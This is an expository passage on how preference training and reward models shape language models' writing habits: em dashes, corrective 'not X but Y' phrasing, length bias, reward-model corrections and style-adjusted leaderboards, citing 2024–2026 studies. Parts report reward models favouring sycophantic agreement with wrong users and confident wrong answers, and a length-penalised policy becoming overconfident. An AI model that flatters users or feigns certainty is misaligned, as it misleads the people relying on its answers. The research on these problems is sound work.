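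How much DPO changes a model also depends on what the earlier stage left to change. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two assistants, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety from Think and 38% from Instruct. DPO then removed more from Instruct than from Think, because Think had little left. The paper attributes Think's early loss to example answers that came from only two other models and were much alike. A figure such as the 43% for OLMo 32B is therefore weak evidence about a model trained on different example answers.

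Studies of similarity between assistants also find an early change. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that answers to open-ended questions were already strikingly similar after supervised fine-tuning, which suggests that the similarity may begin in the base models. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compares OLMo 3 with Tülu 3 at each stage. The distance in meaning between their answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. By the end, the two models were more alike in how densely they used lists but less alike in their use of headers and stock openings, so preference training can evidently push style features in different directions.

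A change in prose between the SFT and DPO checkpoints is good evidence that preference training caused it. It's weaker evidence that contractors' ratings did, because DPO works the same way whether a person or another model chose the winning answer. Li and colleagues don't claim to know what caused the flattening, but they list several possibilities, including example answers that are mostly practical prose and raters who reward conventional stories. They say that choosing among these would require the full training data for every stage and experiments that change one part at a time. They also cite Hamilton and Mimno (2026), who traced the names, settings and professions that recur in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text.

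### The em dash

Many readers treat frequent em dashes as a sign that a model wrote a text. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) suggests models' habit of using them comes from Markdown, which marks headings, lists and bold type in plain text with symbols such as hyphens and asterisks. Much of the web text that models learn from, including programmers' documentation and forum posts, uses Markdown.

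Freeburg proposes that models learn from Markdown to mark boundaries between ideas with dashes of various kinds. The argument is indirect because the em dash isn't a Markdown symbol. When a user asks for ordinary prose, the model drops headings and bullets but can keep the em dash because it is normal punctuation. Preference training then strengthens or weakens the habit, depending on what the raters reward.

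To test this, Freeburg had 12 models write essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, usually ten each. They wrote once without restrictions and once under an instruction to use flowing prose and no Markdown. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for some of them:

| Writer | No restrictions | Told to avoid Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
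| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eight published human essays | 3.23 | – |

The instruction removed nearly all Markdown from every model's essays. GPT-4.1 kept most of its em dashes, as the theory predicts, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped nearly all of theirs. Freeburg attributes this to differences in fine-tuning. He accepts that the theory is hard to test if it can explain both a high rate and a low one.

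Another, simpler explanation for GPT-4.1's result is that nobody had told it to avoid em dashes. When Freeburg banned them by name in a further test, the model's rate fell to 3.86. It still used them fairly often despite the ban, but that doesn't connect its dashes to Markdown.

In the published figures for unrestricted essays, em dashes and Markdown features have a correlation of about 0.57 across all 12 models. A shared origin in Markdown-heavy text would produce this correlation, but so would raters who happened to like both. The sample is also small, and several of the models come from the same companies.

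Freeburg's most direct evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, the only model he tested both before and after its later training. The base version used four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the instruct version used none in 9,241. If both versions used them at the same rate, all four would fall in the base model's text by chance about 5% of the time. That figure assumes the dashes are independent, which may not hold because all four may have come from one essay.

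Even if this result is reliable, it gives the Markdown account little support. The base model used em dashes at about a seventh of the human essays' average rate, so pretraining had not made it overuse them. Its text also contained more Markdown features than the instruct model's, 28 against 5. Meta's later training reduced the use of both em dashes and Markdown, so the comparison can't show how another company's training increased them. Showing that would require the base version of a model such as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has not released.

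The evidence that raters prefer em dashes is no better. Freeburg supposes that raters tend to be technical people who find prose with em dashes precise and articulate. He also considers that they may associate the mark with educated writing. But he didn't ask raters to compare answers with and without em dashes, which would be easy to arrange by replacing the dashes with commas or full stops. He also mentions that models may have learned to use em dashes from digitised nineteenth-century books.

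The large differences between companies suggest that their own choices affect the prose more than the web text they all use. But companies choose pretraining text and example answers as well as ratings, so the differences don't show that the ratings caused the change.

### "Not X but Y"

Models also have a habit of denying one description to replace it with a grander one, as in "This isn't a loaf of bread. It's a piece of history." Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, identifies this as a form of epanorthosis, the classical name for correcting one's own words. He suspects that models learned it from promotional web pages and that raters then rewarded it for sounding confident.

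Boggia counted the figure in texts by three instruct models, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and in human texts of the same genres. The prompts didn't mention the figure. The table gives its rate per 10,000 words and the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance:

| Genre | Human | Models | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
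| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Encyclopaedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

In speeches, the models used the figure about twice as often as people did, and in informal answers they used it much less often. The differences in the other genres could easily be chance. Even the two stronger results are doubtful, because Boggia ran seven tests, and a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.007. The human speeches are also old, and some are by Lincoln and Jefferson, so the comparison can't separate the models' style from changes in oratory since then.

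The counting software adds another uncertainty. Boggia checked an Italian version against passages that two people had annotated. About 82% of the cases it found in model text were genuine, compared with only 17% in human text, because people often write "not" and "but" in the same sentence without correcting anything. If the English version made errors at the same rates, the true figures for oratory would be about 27 for the models and 2.5 for people, an elevenfold gap. In informal answers, the models' shortfall would almost disappear, with about 1.1 for the models and 1.4 for people. This adjustment is rough because the software also misses many genuine cases, but it suggests that the published ratios could be far off in either direction.

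These numbers give no evidence about the cause, because Boggia measured no base model or checkpoints. He argues by analogy with Juzek and Ward's work on vocabulary, and says his measurements can't settle the question. The phrase in Tülu 3's answer shows that a model can write the rhetorical figure after supervised fine-tuning alone. Researchers could find out whether DPO makes it more common by counting it at every OLMo or Tülu checkpoint.

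### Evidence that would identify ratings as the cause

A developer could test the effect of ratings by changing them and keeping everything else the same. It would randomly assign contractors to two versions of the criteria and have both groups label the same answer pairs. One version would leave em dashes to the rater's judgement, and the other would tell raters to ignore punctuation. The developer would then train a policy on each group's labels, using the same SFT checkpoint, method and β, and repeat each run several times. If em dash use differed more between the two policies than between repeated runs of the same policy, the ratings would be the cause.

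A second experiment could estimate how much of an existing habit the ratings explain. Suppose an SFT checkpoint uses 2 em dashes per 1,000 words, and training on contractors' labels raises this to 6. The developer then removes pairs until the answer with more em dashes wins exactly half the time, as Singhal and colleagues did for length, and trains again. If the new policy uses 5, the raters' tendency to choose answers with em dashes accounts for 1 of the 4 that training added. The other 3 might come from the raters' preference for something that accompanies em dashes, such as longer sentences, or from the training method itself. A third run with shuffled labels would help separate these two causes, because any change it produced couldn't depend on the raters' choices.

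The same contractors should also compare answers that differ only in their em dashes. If they show no preference, any effect their ratings had on em dash use came through a confound, and telling them to ignore punctuation would do little to stop it.

For models that already exist, researchers can look for weaker evidence. Juzek and colleagues suggest searching OLMo's public training data for the patterns that they attribute to preference training on the basis of their score. If the words most overrepresented in the preferred responses, compared with the rejected ones, also increase most in frequency between the SFT and DPO checkpoints, the preference pairs are a likely source. The researchers would then need to check whether contractors had labelled those pairs.

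## Correcting the effect and checking the result

A developer who wants to remove a style habit can change the ratings, the reward model, the policy's training or the instructions in the finished product. New ratings are the most expensive option. Adding an instruction costs almost nothing, but the habit stays in the model and can return whenever someone uses the model without that instruction.

### Changing the ratings

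Rewriting the criteria is quick, but the existing labels still reflect the old wording, so the developer has to pay raters to label the pairs again. There is little direct evidence that this works. OpenAI, for example, did not test its suspicion that its instructions had taught InstructGPT to hedge. New criteria are more likely to help with features that raters can see at once, such as bold type, than with accuracy, which crowd workers seldom check.

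Even raters who follow a new rule perfectly can produce labels that favour lists, if the answers with lists also tend to have better content. Developers can avoid this by having raters compare answers of similar length and layout. But a reward model trained only on such pairs gets no information about length, so it may still favour long answers when it scores answers of different lengths.

A cheaper approach is to delete existing pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried this with mixed results. It can require discarding a lot of data. *ODIN* (2024) uses a public set of conversations in which the longer answer won 66% of the test pairs, and balancing pairs like these would mean discarding 32 of every 100.

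Widening the pool of raters changes whose taste the labels reflect. In the experiment by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, general readers mostly liked the AI passages and trained writers mostly rejected them. If both groups rated those passages, the pooled preference would be evenly split with only about 23% of the labels coming from trained writers. But that split would not describe either group, and a wider pool would not correct preferences that all the groups share.

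Experts can also edit answers instead of choosing between two that may both be badly written. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) uses 1,282 paragraphs that language models wrote and expert writers improved, with about eight edits in each. It labels each edited version as better than the original. Since the edited version keeps much of the original content, the label mainly reflects the quality of the prose.

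The researchers trained a small reward model on 1,000 of these paragraphs, then tested it on 4,729 pairs from five datasets. The table shows how often three systems picked the version that people had judged better:

| Pairs | Judges | Trained on edits | Skywork reward model | Pangram, an AI-text detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text against AI text | Experts | 99.8% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
| Long texts, human and AI | Experts | 80.6% | 68.1% | 72.6% |
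| AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Human text against human text | Experts | 67.3% | 34.0% | 47.3% |
| AI answers from Chatbot Arena | Crowd | 51.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| Average of the five | | 74.3% | 60.5% | 65.0% |

The average gives every dataset equal weight, although they differ greatly in size. If each pair counts equally instead, the model trained on edits scores about 70%. The detector scores 65% just by recognising AI text. The rows where that shortcut isn't available are more informative, and the edits clearly helped there, except on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to that site may not share the experts' taste, or they may vote mostly on content.

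Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to choose among edits. For each of 100 drafts, a language model trained on the experts' edits wrote 20 revisions. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, the highest-scoring revision and a random revision from those that scored at least as high as the draft. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft. Overall, the writers' preferences agreed with the reward model's scores 66% of the time.

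The writers earned $100 for every ten sets they ranked, so three rankings of each set cost about $3,000. That is affordable for 100 drafts but expensive for the tens of thousands of prompts a developer might want labelled. The researchers also didn't train a policy on the scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reward model would remain reliable once a policy began to exploit its mistakes.

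### Correcting the reward model's scores

*ODIN* keeps the ratings unchanged and splits the reward model's score into two parts, one for quality and one for length. The model learns to predict raters' choices from their sum. Extra loss terms push the length part to follow the number of tokens and the quality part to have no correlation with it. The developer then discards the length part and trains the policy on the quality part.

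The researchers tried this on a 7-billion-parameter model with about 22,000 pairs. A rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy in predicting raters' choices dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students preferred the resulting policies to others that wrote answers of similar length. The students had instructions to value brevity, among other things.

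The repair was less complete than the near-zero correlation suggests. When raters had chosen the shorter answer, the repaired model chose it only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% before the repair. Together with the model's accuracy on the other pairs, this implies that it chose the longer answer in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% before the repair and 66% for the raters.

The likely reason is that *ODIN* measures the correlation across answers to many different prompts. A reward model can show no correlation across prompts and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in training. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) give the same warning about corrections checked only on pooled answers.

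The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed penalty for length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character. The plain answer about stale bread ends with a sentence of about 70 characters on water moving into the crust. That sentence would lower the answer's score by about 0.07 points, and a sentence of the same length about how much everyone loves bread would lower it by the same amount.

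If the reward model gives the useful sentence more than 0.07 points, including it still raises the total reward. But a reward model with little knowledge of chemistry may give it almost nothing. With β = 0.05, the penalty would then cut the odds of including the sentence to about a quarter of what they were. A length penalty can therefore remove useful detail along with padding, because it applies to every sentence and the reward model doesn't always score useful ones highly enough to offset it.

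A fixed penalty also does not adjust to the scale of the scores. A penalty of 0.07 points may be trivial for one reward model and decisive for another. Huang and colleagues found that their penalty had almost no effect on some reward models and made others prefer short answers.

Their own method estimates the bonus for length from the scores themselves. If answers of about 1,000 characters average 1.2 points and answers of about 2,000 characters average 2.0, the method treats the 0.8-point difference as a bonus for length and subtracts it from the longer answers' scores. A 2,000-character answer that scored 0.5 points higher than a 1,000-character one would then score 0.3 points lower. The method needs no new ratings or training, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

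Across 33 reward models, this correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for the fixed penalty. A version that counted headers, lists and bold text instead of characters gained 1.86 points.

Huang and colleagues also trained policies with DPO on the corrected scores. The table gives results for one of their reward models. The length-controlled win rate estimates how often a policy would beat a reference model if their answers were equally long:

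| Model and scores used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Average characters | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Fixed penalty | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Estimated correction | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before DPO | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| Original scores | 62.8% | 2,365 | 58.9 |
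| Fixed penalty | 67.5% | 1,491 | 60.5 |
| Estimated correction | 69.5% | 1,798 | 60.8 |

Both corrections improved on the original scores, but the estimated correction was only slightly better than the penalty. It also assumes that longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones. Where longer answers are better, the method removes credit they deserve. Developers can subtract only part of the estimated bonus, but they can't tell from the scores how much to subtract.

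### Adding counterfactual pairs for length

A reward model could learn the difference between length and content if its training pairs varied them separately. Bharadwaj and colleagues used this idea for several features, adding at most 1,000 pairs for each. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) applied it to length, starting with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers, changing either the length or the content while keeping the other the same, which produced about 945,000 new comparisons.

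The researchers used an existing reward model to find pairs in which length had decided the outcome. They counted a pair as biased if the model's choice reversed in more than half of the rewrites that kept the content but changed the length. By this measure, 47% of pairs were biased. They then trained new reward models on the reversed choices and on pairs of equal length in which one answer had worse content.

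They used the reward models to train a 3-billion-parameter policy, and a language model judged its answers against those of Llama 2 7B Chat:

| Policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Ordinary reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| ODIN, as rebuilt by Kim and colleagues | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
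| Counterfactual pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The length-controlled win rate nearly doubled, but the ordinary win rate rose by only four points, so most of the improvement comes from the adjustment for length. Even so, winning slightly more often with answers about half as long is a good result. The reward model behind it chose correctly only 50.6% of the time on RewardBench, about the same as chance. On Chatbot Arena pairs in which a much shorter answer had won, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%, so it no longer favoured long answers but still could not pick out good short ones.

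The table also shows that a correction can transfer poorly to another model. Kim and colleagues rebuilt ODIN on a smaller model, and the policy trained with it wrote answers that were half as long as before and won much less often.

### Biases that a linear correction can and can't remove

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, four of them among the strongest available and one older model built on DeBERTa, for several biases at once. They tried to remove each bias without retraining. Before a reward model gives its score, it represents an answer as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over many verbose answers and over many concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages. This difference is a direction in the model's internal space, called a linear probe. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the list for a new answer, the corrected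 list is:

h − (p · h) × p

The term p · h measures how far the answer lies along the verbosity direction. Subtracting it leaves the rest of the list unchanged, and the reward model then computes its score as usual.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, because a longer explanation of a solution can be just as correct as a shorter one. Each problem had a concise correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184 and a verbose correct answer of about 477. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or verbose.

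All five failed this test, but in different directions. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but did much better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer models sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

To test the effect of expressing uncertainty, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer contained the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound certain whether or not it was right.

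The researchers found that removing a direction worked for some biases and not for others:

| Bias | Before the correction | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured verbose answers, and several newer ones penalised them | The gap shrank |
| Uncertainty | All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones | The preference weakened in all five |
| Position of the answer among the options | Results varied by 2% to 28% with position | The variation shrank in three models |
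| Sycophancy | Models agreed with a user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time | Wrong agreement fell only at the cost of correct agreement or other losses |
| Style of particular language models | Scores had correlations of up to 0.4 with individual models' styles | The researchers argue that this method can't remove it |

The corrections did little damage elsewhere. With all three successful corrections applied, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder version of the standard benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The statistical test could rule out only a drop of five points or more. Five points is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

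They also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to new prompts. On mathematics problems, the length correction reduced the average correlation between length and score among answers to the same question from 0.076 to 0.007. But the share of chosen answers that were correct rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Subtracting a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers labeled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and measured how strongly the reward model's preference for high confidence correlated with its ability to identify the correct answer. The full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model. For another, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while subtracting half as much left it unchanged, so a developer has to tune the correction for each reward model.

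Sycophancy is hard to correct because agreeing with the user is often right. The researchers took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added the user's suggested answer. The reward model should favour an answer that agrees with the suggestion only when the suggestion is correct. The direction for agreement therefore overlaps with the one for correctness, and subtracting it weakens both.

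The last bias in the table bears most directly on prose. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable 4,800 answers were to each of ten language models, compared with the other models in the group. For instance, an answer that is unusually predictable to a Qwen model reads like Qwen's own writing. Every reward model's scores rose or fell with some of these measures. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but the strongest would account for up to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers.

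This kind of style consists of many small choices that depend on the prompt and overlap with content, so researchers can't subtract it as a single marker. It is also close to what readers mean when they say a text sounds like a particular assistant. Length is easy to count, so researchers can correct for it far more readily than for a recognisable voice. The study didn't train any policies, so it doesn't show how much of this preference reaches a finished model's writing.

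### Correcting the policy and the product

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so developers change its loss. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) adds a term for the difference in length between the two answers. When the longer answer wins, this term accounts for part of the win, so training raises that answer's probability less. In a hypothetical case where the length term adds 1 point, the predicted chance that the longer answer wins rises from 50% to 73%, and the update shrinks by nearly half.

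*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss counts an answer's probability and reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter, with better performance. These methods need no new pairs or extra training run, but they don't guarantee short answers. Lambert's example from Tülu 3 became nearly twice as long under a version of DPO that controls for length.

Developers can also filter the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, as OpenAI did for goblins. Filtering works better for an odd word than for a sentence structure that also appears in good prose.

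Instructions in the prompt are the easiest correction to make and to reverse. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many questions have no obvious right answer length, so the user should state one and the developer should train the model to obey it. This avoids penalising detail that a reader wants. Instructions about style work less reliably. When Freeburg explicitly banned em dashes, GPT-4.1 used them much less often but did not stop.

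### Scores that adjust for style

Developers often judge a correction by its effect on leaderboard scores, but leaderboards can reward the same habits the reward model did. In AlpacaEval, for example, a language model compares each assistant's answers with a reference model's on 805 instructions, and an assistant could improve its win rate just by writing longer answers.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced an adjustment for length, which *RainbowPO* (2024) describes. The method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the assistant and the difference in length between the two answers. It then estimates how often the assistant would win if both answers were the same length.

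An assistant that wins 60% of comparisons has a score gap of about 0.41. If the regression attributes 0.30 of that to length, 0.11 remains, and the adjusted win rate is about 53%. Adjusting for length in this way raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98.

Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge the answers, introduced a similar adjustment called style control in 2024. It adds differences in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the assistants. Each assistant's score then reflects the visitors' preferences that remain after accounting for these features.

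Neither adjustment shows how people would vote if someone rewrote the answers in the same style. If assistants write longer answers when they have more to say, the regression can credit length with some of the value of the content. The adjusted score would then be too low for an assistant whose answers are long because they contain more useful content. It can also be too high for an assistant that gains votes through a style feature the regression omits.

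Length-controlled win rates can still be manipulated somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* varied only the response length requested from one model, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

The version of a model on a leaderboard can differ greatly from the version released to users. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the model Meta released for download wrote more plainly. LMArena, which ran the leaderboard, published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model for human preference. When the released version entered the ranking, it came 32nd.

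Style control had moved the experimental version only from second to fifth, perhaps partly because it adjusted for length and Markdown but not for emojis or a friendly tone. The two versions may also have differed in content quality, so the fall to 32nd place doesn't measure the value of style alone. The safest check is to test the model that people will use.

### How recent models write

Comparisons of text from 2026 suggest that developers have reduced some of the best-known habits. In July, The Economist asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to write versions of its articles from short summaries. The comparison covered 1.2 million words, according to the magazine's article, which Hindustan Times republished as *How to spot AI writing*. Only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer. The chatbots no longer wrote "delve", but they overused nouns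 made from verbs and words such as "significant" and "increasingly". ChatGPT and Claude also used "not X but Y" more than people did.

Some of these differences may come from the task. The summaries were AI-generated, so they could have suggested some of the vocabulary. The chatbots also could not interview anyone, and The Economist links their sparse punctuation partly to the lack of quotations. The Economist also compared the chatbots' text with American journalism and excerpts from novels, to avoid mistaking its house style for human writing in general.

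Graphite, a marketing agency, made a larger comparison in September. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, describes 10,000 human articles and 10,000 on the same topics from each of nine models. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports an update with a tenth model. Graphite calls a word, phrase or sentence pattern a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as people do and often enough to count reliably. The table compares recent versions from two companies:

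| Measure | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from human word use | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.101 | 0.109 |
| Number of tells | 2,666 | 2,548 | Slightly fewer than Astra | About 3,700 |
| Mannered prose (human = 6.65) | 16.75 | 10.57 | – | 7.91 |

Em dashes fell from 2.92 per 1,000 words in Claude Opus 5's articles to 0.015 in Opus 5.5's. The phrase "is genuinely" also became much rarer, but Opus 5.5 used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. Astra used em dashes 88% less often than the human writers, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often.

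The Economist concludes that AI writing is becoming more like human prose with every update. Graphite's figures support this for Claude's latest version but not for OpenAI's latest, Astra, whose word choice was slightly further from people's than its predecessor's. Both comparisons depend on their human samples, and similarity to human writing isn't the same as quality. Claude Opus 5 supplied the scores for mannered prose (metaphor or flourish used in place of plain statement), so those scores reflect one model's judgments.

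The number of tells is hard to interpret. Graphite counts single words as well as two- and three-word phrases, so one habit can produce several tells. A model with fewer tells could also be easier to recognise if the remaining ones appeared in every paragraph.

### When one habit replaces another

Druck describes tells that change between versions without going away. Only 45% of the tells found in GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra were common to both. Sol, the older model, used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, while Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

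Part of this pattern would appear even if developers did nothing about particular habits. People put "delve" and the em dash on their lists because earlier models overused them. If a new model's habits differ from an earlier model's for any reason, the items on an old list can easily become less common, and a new search will find whatever the new model overuses. To show that well-known habits are fading faster than others, researchers would need to compare them with equally overused features that nobody had complained about.

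Developers may well have targeted the famous habits. Druck suspects that they use special tests to find and remove certain habits, but Franzen notes that the analysis doesn't establish which training decisions caused the changes. The Economist's comparison doesn't establish this either. Changes to the ratings, the examples, the system prompt or an automatic grader could all have made em dashes rarer.

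It is also unclear whether removing em dashes led to more use of "rather than". A writer who stops using dashes needs another way to contrast ideas, and a corrective phrase is one option. But Astra differs from its predecessor in many other ways, and the two changes may have separate causes.

The evidence of substitution is better for length. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty during reinforcement learning. The policy wrote shorter answers but became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. One possible reason is that dropping caveats is an easy way to shorten an answer.

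They also prove that a developer can't always detect this in advance. A successful correction, an excessive one and one that shifts the policy towards another bias can all give the same results on a fixed set of test answers, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only when the policy starts writing answers unlike those in the test.

A developer could run the same training twice, penalising em dashes in only one run, then repeat both runs and count many other features in the models' answers. If "rather than" were consistently more common with the penalty, the developer would know that suppressing em dashes had encouraged the phrase.
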